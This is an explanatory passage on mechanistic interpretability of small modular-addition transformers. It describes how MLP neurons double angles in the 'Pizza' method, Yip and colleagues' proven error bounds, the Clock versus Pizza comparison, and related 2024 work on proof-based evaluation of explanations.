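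In this method, the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle is at half the angle of their sum, or directly opposite. The MLP layer therefore has to double the angle. Each neuron is most active when the midpoint lies in one particular direction, and less active the further the midpoint's direction is from it. The neuron then adds a vector at twice the angle of that particular direction.

Take 8 + 6 on a clock face, where the midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock. If there were twelve neurons, one for each hour, they would respond as follows:

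| Preferred direction | Activity | Direction of the vector it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 o'clock | 1 | 2 o'clock |
| 6 and 8 o'clock | 0.87 | 12 and 4 o'clock |
| 5 and 9 o'clock | 0.5 | 10 and 6 o'clock |
| All others | 0 | None |

The vectors on either side of 2 o'clock balance each other, so the total points to 2 o'clock, the correct answer. With more neurons, the total approaches an integral, the exact area under a curve. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that approximate this area. In the trained model's 512 neurons, the output angles were almost exactly double the preferred angles, which covered the circle fairly evenly.

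Yip and colleagues used this explanation to prove an upper limit on the error of the layer's approximation, which they calculated from its parameters without running the model on every pair of numbers. Relative to the average size of the integral, the limit was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the circle. A limit below 1 shows that the explanation captures something real, but the actual error, which they measured by trying every input, was only 0.03 to 0.05. Most of the difference arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for this.

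They also found a mechanism that the original account of the Pizza method had missed. The Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the model's scores, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula, because most neurons have a weaker component that moves round the circle twice as fast. This component helps with numbers directly opposite each other, where the Pizza method has trouble.

The explanation held for many other models of the same kind, though not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 in total, and in 100 of them every neuron's main input and output periods matched. These 100 models used 358 circles between them, and for 82% of the circles the actual errors were below 0.1.

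*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of their own model against formal requirements. The explanation met them, but tests that grouped the model's internal values into a few categories indicated that it did not fully capture the model's behaviour.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the idea of judging an explanation by the proofs it allows, and applied it to one-layer models without MLP layers that pick the largest of several numbers. A better understanding of the model seemed to allow shorter proofs of its accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A proof has to assume the worst about each one, and together they can outweigh what the explanation gets right. In a language model, such errors could build up over dozens of layers.
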